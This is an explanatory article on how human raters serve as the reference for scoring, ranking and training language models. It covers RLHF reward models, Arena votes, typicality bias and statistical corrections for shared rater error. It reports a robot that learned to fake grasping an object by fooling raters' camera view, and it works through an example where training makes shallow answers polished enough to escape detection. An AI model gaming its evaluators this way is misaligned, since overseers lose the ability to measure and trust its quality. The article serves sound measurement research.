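# Human Raters as a Reference: How the Failures Being Measured Can Corrupt the Judgements That Measure Them

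## What does it mean to use human raters as a reference?

Measuring how good a language model is requires deciding what counts as a good answer. Arithmetic has answer keys, but essays, summaries and advice mostly don't, so developers ask human raters to score an output or pick the better of two. The rater's verdict then becomes the reference, which is the answer treated as correct when scoring an output or another measuring tool. Companies use these verdicts to compare models, to train them, and to check the software that now does much of the rating in people's place. These uses all assume that raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, but sometimes they can't, and sometimes their mistakes match the model's.

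Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, a second or two long, and asking which was better. OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes an early example of raters being misled. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters estimate depth. Even careful raters could have been fooled, because they judged what they could see, and training had moved the robot into a position where that view was misleading.

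### Four uses of a rating

The simplest use of human ratings is to score a model. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used Likert scales to assess factual correctness and completeness. A Likert scale records how strongly a person agrees with a statement, so those nine papers used raters' impressions of correctness as a measure of correctness.

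Ratings are also used to rank models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above three million. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service brings in 100 million dollars a year at the current rate. While it was still called LMArena, the site told voters that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release.

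The third use is training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes a model towards outputs that people score highly. Asking a person about every output would take too much time, so in 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare a small sample of clips and trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model scores the outputs that people never see, the system is trained to raise that score, and people keep making new comparisons as its behaviour changes. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. For language models, people compare written answers instead of clips.

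Finally, human ratings validate other judges. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, and it is usually tested by how often it agrees with people. Arena now trains a reward model on millions of its users' votes and uses the model's predicted votes to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. The company reports that these rankings correlate above 0.98 with those from live votes, and that its reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models do. "Accurate" here means "in agreement with the voters", so a judge that penalised an error most voters missed would be scored as less accurate.

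Developers can easily use one standard for several of these purposes. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), a history of lessons from machine translation, notes how natural it is to train on a measure and then report performance on it. If the measure is human approval, a flaw in the raters can affect training and then go unnoticed in the test.

### Why people became the default

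Researchers have tried to do without human raters. In machine translation, the standard automatic metric was BLEU, which compares a system's output with existing human translations. Saphra and colleagues report that BLEU and similar metrics often failed to predict human evaluators' judgements, and that the problem grew as systems improved because the remaining mistakes were subtler. Researchers who could afford it hired people. Fixed test sets are another alternative, but Chiang and colleagues point out that their questions are rarely open-ended, that the answers can leak into training data, and that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard or even impossible to establish.

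Using raters also has an advantage, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor define. OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a formula by hand to reward backflips, and judged the result much less elegant than the backflip described above. On another robot task, human feedback worked better than feedback computed from the true score, apparently because the raters had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

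So the preference for human raters was reasonable, but the argument for it already treated human judgement as the reference, since the charge against BLEU was that it disagreed with human judgement. Such a comparison could show that metrics were a poor substitute for raters, but not that the raters were right. When translation competitions did turn to human evaluation to pick their winners, critics objected that the rankings lacked the consistency a fair contest needs, and Saphra and colleagues conclude that human annotation offers no universal "gold standard".

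### From votes to scores

One of the three common ways to collect ratings is to have a rater give one output a single score, say from 1 to 5. This is quick, but people use scales differently, and the same person may be inconsistent. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval.

A rater can instead choose between two outputs. Chiang and colleagues chose this format because a crowd of strangers is unlikely to follow one grading rubric, and Christiano and colleagues chose it because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. But a choice alone doesn't show the rater's reason. A rater may have picked the left-hand answer because it was more accurate, better laid out, or just longer.

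Error marking takes more work, because the rater has to mark each mistake in the output, and the score is based on the count. Elangovan and colleagues recommend something similar for factual questions. They suggest splitting an answer into individual facts and checking them separately, so that the verdict depends less on how easy the whole answer is to read.

Pairwise choices need a further step before they can rank anything. Arena's method, Arena's *FAQ* explains, is still the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every competitor a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

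P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of models A and B. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the formula gives a − b = ln 3, or about 1.10. Suppose B wins 60 of 100 votes against a third model, C. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0, which puts B at 0.41 and A at about 1.5. The formula then predicts that A should beat C at odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or about 82% of the time, even though nobody has voted on that pair. Real votes among dozens of models never fit together this neatly, so the software looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

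Reward models in the 2017 work use the same idea. The network assigns each clip a score, and training adjusts the network until the differences between scores match the choices people made.

Now suppose that A won its 75 votes only because its answers were longer. The difference is still 1.10, because the formula's only input is votes, and it cannot separate votes for substance from votes for polish. Polish here means surface features, such as fluency, length, formatting and confident tone, that can change while the content stays the same.

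### Quality, rating and estimate

Using human raters as a reference involves three separate quantities: true quality, the human rating, and the reward model's estimate of that rating. True quality is, for example, whether the gripper holds the object or whether a summary is faithful to its source. (For prose style, it's less clear that true quality exists apart from readers' opinions.) Training raises the estimate directly, but it improves quality only to the extent that the estimate follows the ratings and the ratings follow quality.

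The reward model can misjudge what people want, or the ratings themselves can be wrong, and the two problems need different fixes. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and on the video game Pong the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless volleys. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. With the robot hand, the raters' judgements were wrong. Changing what the raters could see helped, whereas more comparisons from the same camera angle would have taught the reward model to value the trick more reliably.

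Averaging many ratings reduces random error but not the errors that raters share. Mistakes caused by misclicks, tiredness or a passing mood have no consistent direction across raters, so they cancel out as ratings accumulate. If individual scores on a ten-point scale scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2, the average of 100 independent raters has a standard error of 0.2, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.02. But if every rater adds a point for a confident tone, the average of 10,000 is still a point too high, despite its small standard error.

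Early RLHF explicitly allowed for random error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so their model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence. This is a sensible way to handle misclicks, but it doesn't protect against errors that raters share. If the same camera view misleads a hundred raters, their agreement can look just like a strong, genuine preference.

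Collecting more votes does not remove an influence that the raters share. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena on models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models; the average share over the whole period was 17.1%. People had become harder to satisfy, but their preferences between models held steady. In 2024, the period with the most votes, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. It is debatable whether the higher standard is an error, since voters who have seen better answers may be right to expect more. But anyone who used the raw figures to track model quality would have concluded that unchanged models were getting worse.

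Chen and colleagues could detect the drift because the models did not change. They could also remove most of it with an adjustment calculated from other models' votes, which cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The adjustment worked because the drift affected all the models in much the same way.

Shared error, which the reference makes on the same items and in the same direction as the thing being measured, is harder to deal with. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and the raters believe the same, they will mark the wrong answer right and the right answer wrong. A second panel with the same belief will agree with them. The same can happen with matters of taste. If raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to rate familiar, predictable text above equally good but less usual text, and the model also tends to produce familiar text, they will give it a higher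 score for this fault. Shared error can therefore raise a faulty model's score, whereas random error would only make the score less precise.

### An older name for the problem

Personnel psychologists met this problem long before language models existed. An employer who wants to select staff with a test must show that the test predicts performance at work. The measure of performance, often a supervisor's rating, is called the criterion, and it serves as the reference. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the standard example of what can go wrong. A supervisor who knows that an employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test rates that employee's decision making. Knowing the score may influence the rating as much as the employee's ability does. The test and the rating will then agree, and the test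 will look valid even if it predicts little about the work.

Psychologists call this criterion contamination, which means that the criterion includes something that doesn't belong in it. The term covers more than shared error. *Evaluating Criterion*, a chapter in an online textbook, counts both random measurement error and systematic bias as contamination. Only bias in the same direction as the test's own errors will make the test look better than it is.

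The supervisor's case is easy to fix by keeping the test score from the supervisor. Arena does something similar when it hides the models' names until after the vote, so that a famous name can't win votes by itself. But contamination can occur even when raters don't see this information. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) warns that grades from job training, which depend largely on written tests, may reward verbal ability more than the job does. A selection test that also relies on verbal ability would agree with those grades for that reason alone, even if the scores were kept secret. Raters of language models are in much the same position, because hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't hide the answer's polish, which is in the text they have to read.

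By the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists had produced hundreds of studies of whether tests predicted performance. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), it was becoming clear that far more care had gone into the tests than into the measures of performance used to validate them. For language models, the corresponding question is what anyone can still learn from people's ratings if people like an answer because of the same fault the model has, and what else the ratings can be checked against.

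## Why would raters share the models' biases?

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and the people who later rate its output grew up reading the same kind of text. A phrase that is common in that text will seem familiar to the rater, and the model will give it a high probability. If people also like what is familiar, raters and models will share a bias toward common phrases even if neither has influenced the other.

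Contact with models could add to the biases that raters share with them. A rater might ask a chatbot for the verdict, see a model's suggested label before choosing one, or read so much model-written text that their taste adapts to it. Researchers have measured the shared biases directly, though with some gaps, but the claim that contact adds to them still rests largely on argument.

### Why familiar text is easy to like

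Psychologists have described several habits that would make a rater favour familiar text. The mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968, is the tendency to like something more just because one has come across it before. People also tend to treat the ease with which they take something in, called processing fluency, as a sign that it is true or well made. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) recounts a classic experiment on a related habit, in which psychologists asked people whether more English words begin with K or have K as their third letter. More than 70% wrongly said that more begin with K, because those words come to mind more easily.

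These habits are often useful, since familiar wording can be clearer. They cause trouble when the text that is easier to read is no better and the rater has no answer key. Suppose two summaries are equally accurate, but one uses stock phrases and the other needs a second reading. A rater with forty more summaries to read may well feel that the first is better.

Malaviya and colleagues found that annotators' shortcuts can carry over into the data they produce. They had 73 crowd workers write 1,225 reading-comprehension questions, and recorded how long each question took and what the workers typed. Workers who showed more signs of taking shortcuts wrote questions that were easier for models relying on known shortcuts, and models trained on those workers' questions did worse on questions written by other people. The workers wrote questions rather than rating answers, so the study doesn't show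 that raters favour familiar text.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour typical text, a tendency they called typicality bias. Their argument draws on the mere-exposure effect, processing fluency, and a theory that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. This psychology makes the bias plausible but doesn't show how large it is in real ratings.

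### How a slight preference narrows a model

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain mode collapse, in which a trained model gives much the same answer every time although many others would do. In their opening example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one five times. (The coffee files a police report because it got mugged.) Their explanation starts with a formula for what raters reward:

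reward = true utility + α × log-probability under the base model

The base model is the language model before any training on example answers or ratings. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability to measure how typical the answer is. The weight α measures the strength of the raters' typicality bias. Two equally good answers earn the same reward if α is zero, but the more typical one earns more if α is positive. The full formula also has a noise term, which depends only on the question and cancels out later.

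RLHF usually involves more than raising the reward. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the base model's, partly to preserve what the model already does well. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. A high β keeps the model close to the base model, while a low β lets it go further in pursuit of reward. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a known solution:

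new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Putting the raters' formula into this solution turns the typicality term into an extra power of the base probability:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true utility/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the base model gives one of them 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and the split stays at 60/40. If α/β is 1, γ is 2, and squaring both probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, which scale to 69% and 31%. If α/β is 5, γ is 6, and the split becomes 92/8. The raters could be equally biased in both cases, because cutting β to a fifth has the same effect as making their bias five times stronger.

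In this example, the bias only affects raters' choices between equally good answers, but training then extends that preference to everything the model writes. Zhang and colleagues expect the effect to matter most for jokes, stories and other tasks where many answers are about equally good.

Mode collapse can also happen without typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same solution and agree that if two answers have equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same as in the base model. But rewards are rarely equal, and a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in odds. If one answer's reward is higher by 0.01 and β is 0.001, its odds over the other grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*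 (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as only holding it back. A narrow model is therefore poor evidence about its raters' taste, and we have to look at the ratings to learn about that.

### What the ratings show

Zhang and colleagues looked for α in HelpSteer, a public dataset from NVIDIA. About 200 raters in the United States scored its answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *HelpSteer*). Zhang and colleagues used the helpfulness score as the reward and the correctness score as the true utility. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that had the same correctness score.

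They used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to calculate how probable each answer was per token (a word or part of a word). The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival wins about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if raters were unbiased. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

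So raters' scores do lean towards text that a base model finds predictable. It's less clear how much of this leaning is a mistake.

The correctness scores came from raters too, so they may be biased or noisy. If raters also give typical answers too much credit for correctness, a typical answer that ties with an unusual one is actually less correct, and the test understates the bias. If the scores are only noisy, answers with the same score can still differ in correctness, and when the typical answer is more correct, the test counts its win as bias. The noise may be considerable. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that in the first round of collection for HelpSteer's successor, raters' agreement on correctness was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines and the removal of the worst disagreements raised it to 0.79.

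Raters may also prefer predictable text simply because it is clearer. HelpSteer's raters scored coherence, which Wang and colleagues define as consistency and clarity of expression, and those scores had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues didn't hold coherence fixed. They also treat predictability as a source of bias, while Wang and colleagues used nearly the same quantity as an automatic measure of coherence, counting text as more coherent if a base model found it more predictable. Someone could rerun Zhang and colleagues' test on pairs that also match on coherence, although raters' coherence scores may partly reflect familiarity too.

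An improbable answer in this dataset might be a fresh way of putting things, or it might be incoherent. All the answers came from a single 43-billion-parameter model, and many of the tasks were summarising, rewriting or extracting information, which leave little room for originality. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range. Raters are right to mark down garbled answers. The theory most needs evidence from jokes and stories, and HelpSteer provides little of it.

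Zhang and colleagues also checked four other collections of preferences with five smaller base models, counting how often the preferred answer was the one the base model rated more probable. When people compared summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the more probable summary 51.6% to 56.4% of the time, depending on the base model. With 2,500 pairs per test, the margin of error is about plus or minus two points, so 51.6% is indistinguishable from chance. The other three collections gave between 56% and 62%, but GPT-4 rather than people rated one of them, and another mixed human and automatic ratings. The check didn't adjust for quality, so it can't separate a preference for typical answers from a preference for good ones.

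The measured α also can't go directly into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. HelpSteer's answers average 497 characters, or roughly 125 tokens. For two answers of that length, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.57/125, or about 0.005, for the whole answer. If β is 0.1, for example, the unconverted α gives γ = 6.7, which would turn a 60/40 split into 94/6. The converted α gives γ of about 1.05, which hardly changes the split. Long answers usually differ in probability by far more than 60 to 40, so even a small extra exponent can shift the odds between them. But we can't conclude from the HelpSteer figures that human ratings will cause a collapse as large as the one in the worked example.

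### Models narrow before the preference training

If raters' taste were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the loss of diversity should happen when models train on preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

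Two versions of the model, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

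| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs. The training data seems to matter a lot. Think's examples all came from two other language models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered some of the lost variety, which left more for DPO to remove.

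Some of the drop in variety was harmless, because training removes wrong answers, which come in many forms. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this by comparing only correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the drop remained, but on a set of programming problems only 38% did.

Other experiments also point to fine-tuning. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that models which fitted their fine-tuning examples more closely wrote less varied stories, and that adding more examples made this worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two other model families and used an unrelated base model to measure how predictable their stories were. After supervised fine-tuning the stories were 9% less surprising per token in one family and 25% in the other, and DPO added nothing to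 either drop. (The same models, used as judges, hardly changed in their taste for predictable stories.)

These results are evidence against typicality bias as the main cause of mode collapse, at least in these models. Zhang and colleagues call it one cause among several. The results are much weaker evidence on whether raters have the bias. Language models judged some of the Olmo preference pairs, so even the losses from DPO can't be attributed to human taste. The bias could also enter during fine-tuning, if the people who write or select the example answers prefer conventional text. If other models write the answers, those models may already be narrow. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

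The cause of the narrowing matters less to anyone using ratings as a reference, because raters who like predictable text can still give higher ratings to a model that narrowed through fine-tuning alone.

### What contact with models could add

Raters who work quickly to earn more have always had reasons to take shortcuts, and they can now paste both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and submit its choice. This is hard to detect when raters only click on an answer, because there is no written explanation whose style might reveal the chatbot's involvement. Recording keystrokes, as Malaviya and colleagues did, could catch pasted text, but not a rater who reads the chatbot's choice off a phone.

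Suggested labels could have a similar effect without any cheating. Some labelling tools show raters a model's answer to correct, which saves time when the model is usually right. But people tend to stay close to a value they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and an unsure rater may accept the suggestion.

A rater who copies some of a model's answers can repeat more of its mistakes without becoming less accurate. Suppose a rater and a model each choose between two labels, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of the items, and the rater will repeat 20% of the model's mistakes. If the rater instead copies the model's choice on a random half of the items, agreement rises to 84% and the rater repeats 60% of the model's mistakes. The rater is still right 80% of the time, so a check on accuracy would not detect the change. A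 developer who tests the model by its agreement with people would think it had improved.

The calculation assumes that the rater copies half of the labels, but the true share will depend on the task, the pay and the tool. A developer could measure the effect of suggested labels fairly easily by hiding the suggestions from a random half of the raters and comparing the two groups' labels. Secret use of a chatbot is harder to measure because the developer can't control which raters do it.

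Sometimes developers openly replace human raters with models. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the collections that Zhang and colleagues tested, and language models judged part of Instruct's preference data. Wang and colleagues decided against this for HelpSteer in 2023 because they found it hard to trust GPT-4's annotations when its biases were unclear, especially if no person had checked them. Model-rated data is often called "preference data" too, so a developer who wants a human reference has to check whether people made the judgements.

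Exposure to model-written text might also change what raters like. The mere-exposure effect predicts that someone who reads such text every day will gradually come to like its phrasing more, and a rater would then apply that taste even without consulting a model. The evidence for this is thin. Karouzos and colleagues cite two related studies from 2024. In one, people who wrote with a language model produced less varied content. In the other, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that were less distinct from one another. Both studies concern what people produce while using the tool, and someone can accept a chatbot's wording to save effort without liking it any more than before.

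Comparing older ratings with newer ones doesn't settle the question either. The ratings of Reddit summaries date from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and show the weakest preference for probable text. HelpSteer2, from 2024, shows a stronger one, at 56% to 61%. A drift in taste would produce this pattern, but the two collections also differ in their tasks, their raters and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Chatbots can't have caused any slight typicality bias in the older ratings.

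The Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied come closer to a test, because the models stayed fixed. We would expect voters who were growing fond of the models' style to become easier to please, but these voters became harder to please. However, the site's visitors may change from month to month, and a voter can develop a taste for model-like prose and still demand better answers. A proper test would have the same people rate the same human-written and model-written passages before and after months of heavy chatbot use, and compare them with a group that used chatbots very little.

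## What happens to a measurement when its reference shares the fault?

When raters share a model's fault, their ratings can show an improvement that never happened. An invented example shows how, and why correcting the figures or hiring more raters can preserve or even enlarge the false improvement.

### A false improvement

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 300 of the answers are shallow, meaning they say little of use. Raters read every answer and flag the ones that seem shallow. They never flag a good answer by mistake. They catch 90% of the shallow answers written in plain prose, but only 40% of the polished ones.

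At first, 60 of the 300 shallow answers (20%) are polished. The raters flag 24 of these and 216 of the 240 plain ones, so the developer records a failure rate of 24%. Training on the ratings then raises the polished share to 80% and changes nothing else. The raters now flag 96 of the 240 polished answers and 54 of the 60 plain ones, so the measured failure rate drops to 15%.

| | Plain shallow answers (flagged) | Polished shallow answers (flagged) | Measured failure rate | True failure rate |
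|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 240 (216) | 60 (24) | 24% | 30% |
| After training | 60 (54) | 240 (96) | 15% | 30% |

The developer would report that training had removed more than a third of the failures, although the model still gives 300 shallow answers. They couldn't detect the mistake from the flagged total, because the raters would also have flagged about 150 answers if training had actually cut the shallow ones from 300 to about 188 without changing their style.

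Raters who missed 20% of the shallow answers regardless of style would do less harm. They would flag 240 answers both times, so the measured rate would be too low, but the developer would correctly conclude that training had changed nothing. The false improvement arises because raters flag a smaller share of the shallow answers when those answers are polished. To calculate its size, multiply the share of answers that are shallow by the rise in the polished share and by the gap between the raters' detection rates for unpolished and polished shallow answers. This gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

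Training on these ratings would also encourage polish, because the raters miss 60% of shallow answers that are polished but only 10% of those that are plain.

### Correcting the count

Medical screening has a similar problem. A test misses some ill people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how many people are ill. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave what is now the standard correction. For the raters, it is:

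true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of good answers that the raters flag, which is zero here. Before training, they catch 240 of the 300 shallow answers, so their overall detection rate is 80%. The formula gives 0.24/0.80 = 30%, which is right.

After training, the same calculation gives 0.15/0.80 = 19%, so the corrected figures still show a large improvement from 30%. The improvement is not real, because the calculation uses the old detection rate. The raters now catch only 150 of the 300 shallow answers, because most of these answers are now the sort they tend to miss. With the new detection rate of 50%, the result is 0.15/0.50 = 30% again. But to learn the new rate, someone has to find the shallow answers that the raters missed, perhaps by auditing a sample with a better method, and repeat this as the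 model changes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model judges. They show that it still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates for good and bad answers stay the same. They warn that length or style may change these rates, and suggest estimating them separately for, say, short and long answers.

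In the invented example, using separate detection rates for plain and polished answers solves the problem. The 54 flagged plain answers imply 54/0.9 = 60 shallow ones, and the 96 flagged polished answers imply 96/0.4 = 240. This works only if someone can sort the answers by polish and the detection rate within each group doesn't change. If training also makes the polished answers more convincing, so that raters catch 30% of the shallow ones instead of 40%, they flag 72 of the 240. The estimate for polished shallow answers is then 180 instead of 240, and the estimated overall failure rate is 24%.

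Using one set of error rates for two models can even reverse their ranking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two model judges mark Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind for one judge and 22 for the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

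Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's, so no single set of error rates could fit both models. The formula also magnifies mistakes when a judge is weak, because it divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. When Fiedler estimated separate rates for each model, the result was no longer confidently wrong, but one judge's interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points.

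### Asking more raters

Suppose five raters now judge every answer, and an answer counts as shallow if at least three flag it. The raters judge independently, with the same detection rates as before. The majority catches 99% of the plain shallow answers but only 32% of the polished ones. The measured failure rate falls from 25.7% before training to 13.6% after it, so the false improvement grows from 9 points to 12.

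This happens because a majority vote makes the more likely verdict even more likely. A single rater is more likely than not to catch a plain shallow answer and to miss a polished one, so voting reinforces both tendencies. As the panel grows, the majority comes to catch every plain shallow answer and miss every polished one, and the measured rates approach 24% before training and 6% after it.

The majority rule discards useful information from the five raters. If a single flag were enough, the measured rates would be 29.5% and 28.1%, which are close to the truth. The single-flag rule suits this example because these raters never flag good answers. If each rater independently flagged 5% of the good answers by mistake, about 23% of the good answers would receive at least one flag.

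No voting rule helps if all the raters miss the same answers. If five raters each miss the same 144 polished answers and the same 6 plain ones, together they produce the same 15% as one rater, and their perfect agreement is no evidence that they are right.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among model judges, using pairs of responses for which they had trusted labels. For ten judges built on open models, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ into the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

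effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With n = 10, this gives about 3.5. More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent.

The correlation among people may be higher or lower than among these judges. Either way, the effective number measures only the precision of the panel's average.

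### Validating a model judge

Suppose a developer tests model judges by their agreement with the ratings from after training, in which the raters flagged 150 of the 300 shallow answers. A judge that is always right flags all 300, so it disagrees with the raters about the 150 they missed and its agreement is 85%. A judge that shares the raters' blind spot and flags only the same 150 answers scores 100%.

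A judge that never flags anything also scores 85%, because the raters passed 850 of the 1,000 answers. Developers can detect this useless judge with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The useless judge gets a kappa of 0, while the perfect judge gets 0.58. But the judge with the raters' blind spot gets 1, the highest possible value.

A judge doesn't have to copy the raters to agree with them more often than the perfect judge does. If a judge catches 90% of plain shallow answers and 40% of polished shallow ones, as the raters do, but its misses are independent of theirs, it agrees with them 87% of the time on average.

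The perfect judge would seem to get worse over time. Before training, the raters missed only 60 shallow answers, so the judge agreed with them 94% of the time. Agreement fell to 85% because the raters started missing more, but a developer who trusted them would blame the judge.

The statistical correction doesn't help the perfect judge if the raters' verdicts are treated as the truth. Measured against those verdicts, the judge detects 100% of failures but raises a false alarm on 150 of the 850 answers that the raters passed, or 17.6%. The formula then changes the judge's estimate of the failure rate from 0.30, which is correct, to (0.30 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.176) = 0.15, which is the raters' incorrect figure.

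Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they treat human judgement as the truth. In their test on Chatbot Arena, the correction brought a model judge's estimates of six models' win rates closer to those from human votes.

Judges that match human coders about equally often can also differ greatly from one another. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, had language models label 2,459 replies to YouTube videos, using 20 combinations of model and prompt. When labelling whether a reply was rational, most combinations matched the human coders about 85% of the time, yet all but four estimated a share of rational replies that differed significantly from the human estimate. The models also agreed with one another more than with the coders, which suggests that many of their disagreements with the coders had a common source.

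Stolwijk and colleagues use the human labels as their reference and call these departures from them bias. Without another check, the same pattern could also mean that the coders had a blind spot the models didn't share.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Statisticians have methods for estimating raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes one, the Dawid-Skene model from 1979. Software fits the model by alternating between estimating which answers are shallow and estimating how often each rater makes mistakes, until both sets of estimates stop changing.

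This can work because the pattern of agreement among raters contains information about their error rates. Three raters who each flag or pass an answer can produce eight combinations of verdicts, and because the frequencies of the eight must add up to 1, seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of shallow answers, three detection rates and three false alarm rates. The calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an answer is shallow, knowing that one rater misjudged it doesn't help us predict whether another will.

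The raters in the example violate conditional independence even if they never speak to each other. When one of them misses a shallow answer, the answer is probably polished, so the others will probably miss it too. After training, each rater flags 50% of the shallow answers. If their judgements were conditionally independent, two raters would both flag 25% of them, but the actual figure is 29%.

This small discrepancy is enough to make the method's estimates wrong. Given three such raters and a very large number of answers, the Dawid-Skene model estimates that 27% of the answers were shallow before training and 18% after it. It estimates the raters' detection rate after training at 68% and their false alarm rate at 3%, when the true values are 50% and 0%. In effect, it counts many of the polished shallow answers as good ones that raters sometimes flag by mistake. The estimates also fit the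 frequencies of all eight combinations exactly, so the developer can't detect the error by checking the fit.

Two raters can be enough if they judge two batches of answers with different shares of shallow ones. Each batch supplies three independent numbers, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. This also assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both batches. A developer couldn't use the outputs from before and after training as the two batches, because the raters' detection rate fell from 80% to 50% between them.

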